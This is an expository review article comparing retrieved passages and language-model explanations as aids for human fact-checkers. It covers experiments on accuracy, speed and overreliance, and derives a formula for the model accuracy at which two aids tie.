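# Retrieved evidence and model explanations as aids for human fact verification

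## The verification task, the aids and the measures

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a statement is true, or whether the evidence supports it. Journalists and professional fact-checkers verify public claims. Crowdworkers and paid raters do the same work for the companies that build large language models, whose output contains many factual statements, some of them false. The person who judges the claim, called the verifier, can be given aids. A search system can supply passages to read, and a language model can supply an argument, a verdict, a confidence estimate, or a conversation. The effect of these aids on accuracy is hard to measure, because a model that is usually right will raise most people's scores even if none of them can tell when it is wrong.

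In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The claim is true, since Voyager 2, which flew past in August 1989, is the only craft to have visited, and the Wikipedia evidence lists 14 moons. Few people know both facts, and the claim comes from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that crowdworkers wrote to mislead other crowdworkers. Participants who saw such claims without any aid judged 59% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

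AI developers depend on judgments of this kind in training and evaluation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a false answer from a true one, the method rewards answers that merely look right, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study. In evaluation, models now do much of the grading, but developers still use human ratings to check the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an automated grader that looks for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. People independently judged the claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly catch more errors than the people did.

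Human labels are an unreliable standard even without a model involved. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled the same 200 claims and agreed on 73% of them. A small model agreed with each student slightly more often, on 76.5% and 77% of the claims. The paper takes this as support for using the model as a judge, but it equally suggests that one person's label is weak evidence of the correct label.

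Specialists also make many errors when verifying claims in their own fields. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in fields where each had published, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The researchers had planted errors in four in five of these claims, so the specialists must have missed at least about a quarter of the planted errors, even if they misjudged every sound claim. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they audited the written rationales of successive AI agents instead of labelling claims from scratch. This large gain combines the effect of the rationales with the effect of going over the same benchmark again, and only a control group could separate the two.

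### The aids

Aids differ in how much of the judging they leave to the verifier, and retrieved passages leave the most. They are source text, in its original words, that a search system selected as relevant to the claim. One passage for the Neptune claim describes Voyager 2 passing the moons Nereid and Triton and then covers the planet's magnetic field. The reader still has to work out whether any other craft has been there and how many moons there are. Passages can help only if the search found the right text, so researchers also report retrieval recall, the share of claims for which the passages contain the evidence needed to judge the claim.

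Selected quotes give the verifier much less to read. A model picks out the few sentences that bear most directly on the claim and shows them word for word with their sources. The verifier still draws the conclusion.

An explanation is text in which a model argues for a verdict, whether or not the text reflects how the model reached it. For the Neptune claim, ChatGPT named Voyager 2, gave the count of 14 moons and concluded that the claim was true. The verdict is the model's stated judgment of true or false, which an interface can show with or without the explanation. A confidence score is a number or word that indicates how likely the verdict is to be right. Jain and colleagues ran their model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of correctly formatted runs that agreed with the majority verdict as the confidence score.

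Two-sided arguments return some of the judging to the verifier, who must choose between opposing cases. A contrastive explanation presents one argument that the claim is true and one that it is false. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, in one or more rounds. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues an assigned side, right or wrong. When the verifier sees both sides, even a bad argument can be informative. For example, ChatGPT's argument against the Neptune claim counted proposals for future missions as visits and held that 14 moons contradicted "more than 13".

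In a conversation, the verifier can question the model, ask where a fact came from or raise an objection. How much of the judging the model does depends on what the person asks. Conversation also makes it harder to tell what the person relied on. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the usual measures assume the person accepts or rejects a single piece of advice, whereas in a long exchange the model influences the person over many turns and also affects the framing of the question.

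### The standard experiment

Researchers testing these aids need claims they already know to be true or false, and labelling such claims is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators checked claims from language models' answers from scratch and recorded the web page and passage that supported each judgment, at about $7.50 a claim. Two more annotators, who could see the recorded passages, relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. This agreement supports the annotators' reading of the evidence much more than their search for it. Jain and colleagues used the majority label from three raters specially trained in fact verification. Huang and colleagues produced false claims more cheaply by altering sentences from real reports and confirming only that each alteration introduced an error.

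The researchers then randomly assign verifiers to groups, give one group no aid, and give each of the others a different one. Separate groups matter because a person who has just worked with explanations may read passages differently. Si and colleagues recruited 80 crowdworkers, 16 to a group, and gave each person 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims. The others also saw ten retrieved passages, a ChatGPT explanation, a contrastive explanation, or both passages and an explanation. For every claim, the researchers recorded the person's answer, the time it took, and their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Jain and colleagues ran ten groups averaging 72 people. One group had no aid, one saw a debate, and each of the other eight saw a different selection of the model's search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores.

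Some experiments give the verifier a different question. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) first had participants judge claims true or false with no time limit, but in pilot sessions people read the source documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore gave the 208 participants in the main study five minutes per claim and a choice between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. That choice measures willingness to accept a verdict, which is not quite the same as accuracy about the claim.

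When the aid appears also matters. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice. In 20 of them, people answered alone first, then saw the advice and could revise their answers. Only four showed the advice from the start (some papers did both). Answering first lets researchers see who changed their mind, but committing to an answer also makes people think harder, and designers have used it to counter excessive trust. A study that measures reliance this way may therefore find less reliance than there would be in everyday use. Si and colleagues and Jain and colleagues instead showed the aid from the start and used an unaided group for comparison.

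### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means not following it when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Someone can distrust a system and still use its answer to save time.

Agreement with the model is easy to count, but it doesn't show that people followed the model, because they may have reached the same answer themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred when a person's first answer already matches the advice. Raees and Papangelis list every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, and their table shows a flaw in the most traditional measure. It counts a person who was wrong at first, received wrong advice and stayed wrong as a case of overreliance, though the advice may have changed nothing. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation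 Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticizes studies that record only a single, AI-supported answer for the same reason.

This flaw in the traditional count is serious in fact verification, because claims that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. A claim is model-right if the model's verdict on it is correct, and model-wrong otherwise. In the study by Si and colleagues, people without any aid were correct on 61% of the model-right claims and 49% of the model-wrong ones. By the traditional count, these unaided crowdworkers "overrelied" on ChatGPT for 51% of the model-wrong claims, even though they had not seen its output. In a set of low-confidence claims that Jain and colleagues examined, unaided people were correct on 71.3% of the model-right claims and 61.5% of the model-wrong ones.

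The remedy is to compare aided and unaided people on the same claims that the model got wrong. Jain and colleagues define overreliance as the drop in accuracy that the aid causes on those claims. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, applies the idea case by case and counts an error as overreliance only if an unaided reviewer got the same item right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a rate of acceptance. For each case, it takes the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI, since only people who disagree can be swayed by its advice, and calculates the proportion by which that share is smaller in the group that saw the advice.

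Even this measure is imprecise, because it sorts claims by the model's final verdict, which can be wrong when the quotes are good. Jain and colleagues concede that people who saw only the quotes may have done well on claims the model got wrong because the quotes were sound.

### Aided accuracy and the tie between two aids

How often people follow a model does not determine how accurate they are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy can range from 33.3%, if they reject only correct advice, to 100%, if they reject only incorrect advice.

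Accuracy has to be split by whether the model was right. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *r* the accuracy of aided people on model-right claims, and *w* their accuracy on model-wrong claims. Their overall accuracy is

A = p·r + (1 − p)·w

The same formula applies to unaided people. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so the two unaided figures from Si and colleagues give 0.78 × 0.61 + 0.22 × 0.49, or about 58%. Allowing for rounding, this matches their reported 59%.

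A verifier who accepts every verdict has *r* = 1 and *w* = 0, and so scores exactly *p*. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, use this case to argue against overall accuracy as a measure of explanations, because a verifier who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90%. Their alternative score sorts answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation, and weights the groups equally. This isolates the skill of catching errors, but A remains the right quantity for estimating how many errors will get through in practice, since that depends on *p*.

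Now take two aids. Aid 1 does better on model-right claims (r₁ > r₂) and aid 2 does better on model-wrong claims (w₂ > w₁). Setting their overall accuracies equal gives

p·r₁ + (1 − p)·w₁ = p·r₂ + (1 − p)·w₂

p·(r₁ − r₂) = (1 − p)·(w₂ − w₁)

p* = (w₂ − w₁) / [(r₁ − r₂) + (w₂ − w₁)]

Aid 1 is better overall when *p* is above p*, because its advantage then applies to more of the claims, and aid 2 is better overall when *p* is below p*. If one aid is better on both kinds of claim, it is better overall at every value of *p*, and the two never tie.

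In an invented example, people with an explanation correctly judge 90% of the claims the model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. The figures are 80% and 60% for people with retrieved passages, and 65% and 50% for people with no aid. Compared with the passages, the explanation raises accuracy by 10 points when the model is right and lowers it by 20 points when the model is wrong, so the two aids tie when the model is right on 0.20 / (0.10 + 0.20), or two thirds, of claims.

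| Accuracy of the model alone (invented) | No aid | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 72% | 70% |
| 66.7% | 60% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 90% | 63.5% | 78% | 85% |

The same thing can happen in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials. In one condition, participants followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. In another, with a richer interface, they did so 77.4% and 35.4% of the time. If every override of wrong advice produces a right answer, as it must on a true-or-false question, accuracy rises from 61.8% in the first condition to 66.9% in the second. Yet the researchers found that participants were no better at telling good advice from bad. Participants just followed more of both, which would have lowered their accuracy if the model had been right less than about 47% of the time.

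The formula holds by arithmetic, but it can forecast results with a different model only if *r* and *w* stay the same, and they may not. A better model makes fewer errors, but those that remain are probably harder to catch and may come with more polished arguments. People who learn that the model is usually right may also stop checking. The tie point is most reliable for comparing two aids on a different mix of the same sorts of claims. It is especially useful for experiments in which the researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong, because that choice partly determines overall accuracy.

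### Three yardsticks

"The aid works" can mean that people do better with it than without it. This is the easiest standard to meet when the model has more relevant knowledge than the verifier, and it is the relevant one when a person will make the decision regardless. Testing it requires a proper baseline of how people do without the aid. When Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to mathematics problems, the students were right 80.9% of the time with the model's reasoning in view and 83.6% of the time with the answer alone.

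A designer choosing which aid to show needs to compare the aids with each other, which is a harder test than comparing each with no aid. In the invented example, the explanation is better than no aid in every row of the table, but it is still the wrong choice when the model is right only 60% of the time. Time also matters, since a slightly less accurate aid that takes half as long may let a team check twice as many claims.

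The most demanding yardstick is the model alone. People with an aid beat it only if A > p, which rearranges to

(1 − p)·w > p·(1 − r)

The left side is the share of all claims on which people correct the model, and the right side is the share on which they change a correct verdict to a wrong one. As *p* rises, people have fewer errors to correct and more correct verdicts they could change, so at *p* = 0.9, *w* must be more than nine times 1 − *r*. The invented explanation meets the condition only while the model's accuracy is below 80%, so its users in the bottom row, though more accurate than both other groups, would have done better by copying the model. Jain and colleagues saw this pattern in their full set of claims, where aided raters outperformed unaided ones but fell short of the AI.

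Researchers call it complementarity when people and a model together are more accurate than either alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) notes that a team which beats the person but not the AI suggests underreliance, since the person would have scored higher by deferring more. But a verifier who always defers scores exactly *p*, the AI's accuracy. To score higher, the verifier has to reject some of the AI's verdicts and be right about which ones.

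## Retrieved passages compared with model explanations

Retrieved passages and model explanations can start from the same search results, but an explanation leaves the verifier much less to read. It should therefore save time, though people may accept the model's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. Two experiments compared these aids directly and measured both speed and accuracy. One, from 2023, used GPT-3.5. In the other, from 2026, people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from articles.

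### The experiment with GPT-3.5

Si and colleagues drew 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, keeping only those that need at least two Wikipedia sentences to check, so that finding one matching line would not be enough. A search system retrieved the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim. These paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. The interface displayed the top paragraph in full and highlighted words from the claim, and readers could click to open the other nine. The instructions discouraged readers from searching the web.

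To produce the explanations, the researchers gave ChatGPT the same ten paragraphs along with the claim and asked whether the claim was true based on that evidence. ChatGPT's verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims. Without the paragraphs, its accuracy was only 59.5%, about the same as that of people with no aid. So people who saw only an explanation still benefited from the search.

People judged 73% of claims correctly with passages and 74% with an explanation, compared with 59% with no aid. Both gains over no aid are much larger than chance would explain, but the one-point gap between the two aids could be due to chance. People were much faster with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 minutes with passages. The ten paragraphs averaged 188 words each and would take almost eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so people with passages must have read selectively.

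Overall accuracy was nearly the same with explanations as with passages because explanations did better on the claims ChatGPT had judged correctly and much worse on the others.

| Aid | Accuracy on model-right claims | Accuracy on model-wrong claims | Overall accuracy (calculated, *p* = 0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 58% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 74% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 76% |
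| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% | 69% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 77% |

The last column applies the accuracy formula to the two columns before it. The results differ a little from the reported averages, probably because each person saw a different sample of claims.

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right 35% of the time. That is 14 percentage points lower than for people with no aid, and below the 50% expected from guessing. People who read the passages were right on 54% of the same claims, even though ChatGPT had the same passages in its prompt when it made its mistakes. The 19-point gap between the two aids is a little more than twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate), calculated from the spread of scores in each group. That is reasonable evidence of a real difference, but its size is uncertain.

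These figures give a tie point from real data. Explanations gain 8 points over passages on model-right claims and lose 19 on model-wrong claims, so

p* = (0.54 − 0.35) / [(0.87 − 0.79) + (0.54 − 0.35)] = 0.19 / 0.27 ≈ 0.70

Suppose people's accuracy with each aid stays fixed, both on claims the model gets right and on claims it gets wrong. The two aids would then produce equal overall accuracy if the model were right on about 70% of claims. ChatGPT was right somewhat more often than that, so explanations came out slightly ahead. If the model were right on 60% of claims, people would be 69% accurate with passages and 66% accurate with explanations. If it were right on 90%, they would be 77% accurate with passages and 82% accurate with explanations.

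The 8-point gain has a standard error of about 5 points, and changing the gain by that much in either direction puts the tie point anywhere from 59% to 86%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the better aid depends on the model's accuracy, but it gives only a rough estimate of the tie point.

ChatGPT alone was 78% accurate, which was higher than the average in any of the five groups. Judging by the average and spread of the scores, about two thirds of the people who saw passages, and a similar share of those who saw an explanation, would have scored higher by copying ChatGPT's verdicts. The group that saw both aids came closest to ChatGPT's accuracy, at about 77% by the formula.

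Because explanations save time, more people could check each claim. Three people with explanations need about three minutes per claim in total, not much more than one person with passages. If the three judged independently and the claims were equally hard, a majority vote would be right on about 95% of the claims the model judged correctly and 28% of those it got wrong, or 81% overall. That is more accurate than one person with passages, but the vote would catch fewer of the model's errors than one person with an explanation does. Adding more voters would bring the majority closer to ChatGPT's verdicts. Real verifiers who read the same misleading text would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain in overall accuracy would probably be smaller.

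### Combining the aids, and the limits of 16 people

People shown both aids took about 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with passages alone, so they evidently read the passages. Si and colleagues' results do not support the statement in their introduction that combining the aids significantly reduced overreliance. Accuracy on claims the model got wrong rose from 35% with the explanation alone to 43% with both, but the reported p-value is 0.15, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study's p-values also match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.30 for this comparison.

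The evidence for the opposite conclusion, that adding passages to an explanation does nothing, is just as weak. With 16 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about one standard deviation, which here is about 11 points of overall accuracy, or 20 to 25 points on model-wrong claims. A real improvement of 8 points would usually go undetected. In the table, people shown both passages and an explanation were as accurate as those shown only the explanation on model-right claims, and more accurate on model-wrong claims, so the best estimate favours showing both if accuracy matters more than time. Compared with passages alone, accuracy with both was 8 points higher on model-right claims and 11 points lower on model-wrong claims, but neither difference is statistically significant.

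The results for contrastive explanations are clearer because the differences were larger. Seeing an argument for each side made people less likely to accept ChatGPT's errors, raising their accuracy on claims it got wrong from 35% to 56%, but it also lowered their accuracy on claims it got right from 87% to 73%. Both changes are statistically significant. By the same formula as before, contrastive explanations give higher overall accuracy than ordinary ones only when the model is right on fewer than 60% of claims.

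### The reasons people gave

Participants also wrote down how they reached each judgment, and Si and colleagues sorted these comments. People can be wrong about what swayed them, but their comments show what they noticed.

When people with only an explanation overruled a wrong verdict, their most common reason (40.7% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim, written in flowery language, was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false but gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx. A participant noticed that these details matched the claim and marked it true. This check works only if the error produces a visible inconsistency. When the explanation was coherent and readers knew nothing about the topic, they had little other basis for judging it, and many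 wrote that they had trusted ChatGPT.

When people with both aids correctly overruled ChatGPT, they cited the passages in 63.5% of cases and a contradiction in the explanation in only 15.9%. So the passages gave people a way to catch errors that ChatGPT explained coherently, though the experiment was too small to show how much this raised their accuracy.

People also rejected correct verdicts. Those who saw only an explanation most often did so because of personal knowledge or a guess (46.4%). One person recalled a tour of Alcatraz and accepted a false claim that the prison had rewarded inmates with time in a music room. Poor reasoning in the explanation accounted for another 25% of these rejections. Among people who saw both an explanation and retrieved passages, the main causes were misreading the passages (38.1%) and finding too little evidence in them (28.6%). For the false claim that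 the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, ChatGPT listed nine tours and rejected the claim as unsupported. One participant found only a couple of tours in the passages but still marked the claim true.

When shown contrastive explanations, in which ChatGPT was assigned to argue both for and against a claim, people most often chose whichever argument seemed stronger (41.8% of cases). In another 26.9%, ChatGPT failed to argue for one of its assigned sides, so both texts supported the same answer and people adopted it. This accidental agreement probably helped. The claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins was harder to judge. The supporting text ranked him third and the opposing text ranked him fifth, which is correct, but neither gave readers a way to tell which number was made up.

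Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People with any of the aids reported average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, both when they were right and when they were wrong. People who saw passages, with or without an explanation, were more confident than people who saw only text by ChatGPT, even when they were wrong. So although passages helped people avoid the model's errors, they did not make people more cautious.

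People spent about the same time on a claim whether its explanation was right or wrong. In the group that saw only an explanation, people who took longer tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.54), while in the other groups time and accuracy were barely related. Sixteen people are too few to draw firm conclusions from this.

### Checking answers extracted from an article

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested a more routine kind of verification. Researchers and lawyers now use language models to read documents and fill in tables, and someone has to check the entries. The experiment used three news articles about threatened species and five fields for each, such as the study's location, the threats to the animal and the main finding. Each of 162 crowdworkers judged 15 extracted answers, of which 30% were wrong on average.

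The crowdworkers formed three groups of 54. One group had the full article as a searchable PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a standard formula that ranks text by the words it shares with a query. The third saw an explanation by GPT-OSS:20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that had the full article in its prompt.

The researchers prompted the model to justify the given answer, even when it was wrong. Sometimes the model instead explained why the answer was incorrect, and the researchers kept those explanations unchanged. Participants were told that "a different AI will check the answer" and explain whether it was correct, but the same model had produced the answers. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to one-sided arguments when they believe they are reading an independent check. A model that was free to disagree with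 the answer would presumably have helped people find more errors.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers detected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

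The differences in speed are statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy are not (p = 0.08). The acceptance rates differ much more. Since 70% of the answers were right, a perfect checker would accept 70%. People with an explanation accepted 86.5%, so they must have accepted many wrong answers.

The last two rows of the table are calculations from the reported averages. Let *a* be the share of right answers that people accept and *d* the share of wrong answers that they detect. Then

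accuracy = 0.7·a + 0.3·d

acceptance = 0.7·a + 0.3·(1 − d)

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%. The results are approximate because the share of wrong answers was 30% only on average and the researchers excluded some responses. They agree with the study's statistical test, in which people with an explanation detected significantly fewer wrong answers than either other group.

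People given explanations missed about six in ten of the errors, compared with two in ten for people given passages. Overall accuracy with explanations stayed respectable only because people accepted nearly every right answer and most answers were right. People given explanations were also no less confident than the others. By the tie-point formula, explanations would match passages if about 74% of the answers were right, and would match the full article only at about 82%.

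People who read passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people who had the full article. This underreliance appeared mainly on what Irons and colleagues call synthesized answers, which summarize a finding or list several items from different parts of the article. Three paragraphs may not contain every item on a list, and people who can't find support for an answer may decide it is wrong.

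Explanations also reduced accuracy most on synthesized answers. On simple answers, such as where a study was done, all three groups were about equally accurate. On synthesized ones, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They also scored higher than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory and needs further testing. It suggests giving people passages to check facts that sit in one place, and the whole document to check summaries.

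Two features of the design affect how far the results carry over. GPT-OSS had answered all 15 questions correctly, so the researchers had it write plausible but deliberately wrong answers, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta. Some of these errors are easy to catch for anyone who looks at the source. The researchers also excluded articles for which a participant had hardly opened the aid, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The figures therefore describe people who look at the aid, and error detection in everyday use could be lower.

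### How far the two experiments agree

In both experiments, explanations were the faster aid, overall accuracy was about the same with either aid, and people with explanations missed more errors. The tie points are also close, at 70% and 74%, but this is partly a coincidence because Si and colleagues measured reliance on a model's own verdict, whereas Irons and colleagues measured the effect of a text meant to defend an answer whether or not it was true.

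Checking answers with passages took 2.5 times as long as with explanations in the GPT-3.5 study, but only 1.3 times as long in the extraction study. Most of this difference is probably due to the amount of text, since people had ten paragraphs to look through in the GPT-3.5 study and three in the extraction study. The people checking extracted answers also knew that the evidence had to be in one particular article, which makes searching easier than with an open question about the world. Designers can therefore save some of the time by showing fewer and better passages. However, the time comparison in the extraction study is flawed because it counts only correct judgments. In the explanation group, these were mostly acceptances of right answers, which may be quicker than finding an error.

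The experiments also differ on whether people improve on the model's accuracy. Most people in the GPT-3.5 study scored lower than ChatGPT alone, whereas every group in the extraction study beat the 70% they would have scored by accepting every answer. But the researchers set that 70% by planting errors, and the model's unaltered answers were all correct. The result shows that people can catch planted errors, not that they would improve on this model's real output.

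### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) reported a spring 2023 experiment comparing a conventional search engine with direct answers from GPT-3.5. Ninety crowdworkers picked the SUV in each pair with more cargo space for its length. Those using the search engine took an average of 3.4 minutes per pair, and those using GPT-3.5 took 1.6 minutes. On four easy pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate (92% with search and 95% with GPT-3.5). On the fifth pair, which included a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 often got wrong, accuracy was 93% with search and 47% with GPT-3.5.

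The 47% overstates how well people detected the error. GPT-3.5 gave different answers depending on how people phrased the question, and 24 of the 51 people who used it received correct information. All 24 chose the right car, and all 27 who received wrong information chose the wrong one. Most of those 27 had made a single query, often by pasting in the whole question, while everyone who made four or more queries got correct information. The tool gave no sources, so nothing on the screen could have revealed the error. One car is a limited basis for an estimate, but the result is more extreme than any in the two main experiments.

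A Chinese study, *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. Participants at four education levels, from elementary school to master's level, judged 140 claims from Chinese news and rumour-debunking sites with no aid, with the search engine Baidu, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. The researchers write that GPT-4o helped more than web search in all groups, but their table shows this in only six of eight comparisons. At every education level, people who used GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o alone.

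GPT-4o's advantage over web search was larger when it was more accurate. On claims from before the end of its training data, GPT-4o alone was right 78% of the time, and people who used it scored an average of 4.5 points higher than people who used Baidu. On later claims, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time, and the advantage was less than one point. This fits the tie-point formula, with a tie at roughly 70%. But each combination of aid and education level had only three people, and Guo and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the claims GPT-4o got wrong, so the match could easily be luck. The advantage also varied with education. On the earlier claims, it was more than 10 points among people with elementary schooling and almost zero among master's students.

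Part of the harm from explanations may come from the verdict they give rather than from shortening the text. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 100 crowdworkers full web pages about political statements and gave another 100 workers summaries of those pages by a small Llama model. They asked the model to summarize what was relevant to the statement but did not ask it to judge the statement. Workers rated each statement on a six-level truthfulness scale, and both groups matched the expert rating 31% of the time. The group with summaries completed about 15% more judgments in the same time.

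This suggests that a model can condense evidence without making people less accurate, but the test was not demanding. Neither group did well, given that guessing would match the experts about 17% of the time, so a modest harm from the summaries would be hard to detect. About 85% of workers also opened only one link per statement, which limited how much time summaries could save and how much harm a bad one could do. Roitero and colleagues did not separate accurate summaries from misleading ones.

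Warren and colleagues studied what an explanation adds when people already have the AI's verdict and can open two source documents. People who saw an explanation of the verdict relied on the AI's wrong predictions 39.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, but explanations had no statistically significant effect on reliance. Among people who saw an explanation, 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't, so explanations evidently replaced some reading of the sources.

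Explanations can also help people detect errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw its explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, the highest figures for any kind of support in the study. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answer. The study did not test retrieved passages, which LSAT questions hardly need because they contain the information required to answer them. A reader can therefore check each step of an explanation against the question. To check an explanation of a fact such as how many moons Neptune has, the reader also needs the source.

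## Why people accept wrong explanations

### The cost of checking

People who could check an explanation often don't, because checking takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat this as a choice that people make without fully noticing it. Accepting an AI's answer takes almost no effort, while doing the task alone or checking the AI's work takes time and thought. People make that effort when the likely benefit outweighs it.

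The paper gives no formula for this choice, but a simple one captures the idea. Let *q* be the chance, in the person's view, that the AI is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch and correct the error, *v* the value of a right answer and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is then worthwhile when

q·d·v > c

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. If the suggested exit was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. They did not subtract the errors people make without AI help.

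One experiment varied the size of the maze. The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on grids of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it on grids of 50 by 50. Following a ready-made path saves little work in a small maze but a lot in a large one, which is tedious to solve alone. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the highlighted path with a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The list contained the same information, but people had to trace each step themselves.

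People stopped accepting mistakes they could see at a glance. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions, though that is too few people for a precise estimate. In another experiment, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. By the formula, a person who expects one wrong suggestion in five, and would always catch it, gains an average of 0.2 cents per maze from checking at the low rate and 10 cents at the high rate.

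Mazes differ from factual claims because everything needed to check the answer is on the screen. An explanation of a factual claim helps people reach an answer with less work, but it doesn't make the facts it contains any easier to check. The formula also implies that people will check less as models improve, because *q* falls.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, they think it matters much less whether the explanation describes how the AI actually reached its answer. They compare useful explanations to solutions of NP-complete problems, which can take an enormous search to find but are quick to check.

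Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations failed to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In three more, they outperformed both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five, which include the maze experiments and two on trivia and Wikipedia questions, explanations led to complementarity. These are also the only five in which Fok and Weld judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer.

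Fok and Weld made these judgments about studies whose results were already public, which makes the match less impressive. Some of the judgments are also debatable. For example, the table lists written explanations for an LSAT-based logical reasoning task as not allowing verification, but explanations made people much more accurate in the 2026 LSAT experiment.

The argument is more convincing for factual claims. Fok and Weld give the example of a question about where Albert Einstein was born, answered with a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm, Germany. A reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. A model might instead write, in its own words, that Einstein was born in Munich, where his father and uncle founded an electrical company. The company was real, and the family did move to Munich, the year after his birth. A reader could see that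 this explanation is coherent, but couldn't tell from the text alone that the birthplace is wrong.

A faulty explanation can also lead a careful reader to reject a correct answer. A reader who avoids that mistake still has to work out the answer from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

Even source text may be able to prove a claim but not disprove it, or the reverse. A maze path that crosses a wall shows only that this route fails, not that every route does. Similarly, ruling out other visits to Neptune requires a source that covers all missions, not just a passage about Voyager 2.

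### Length and confidence

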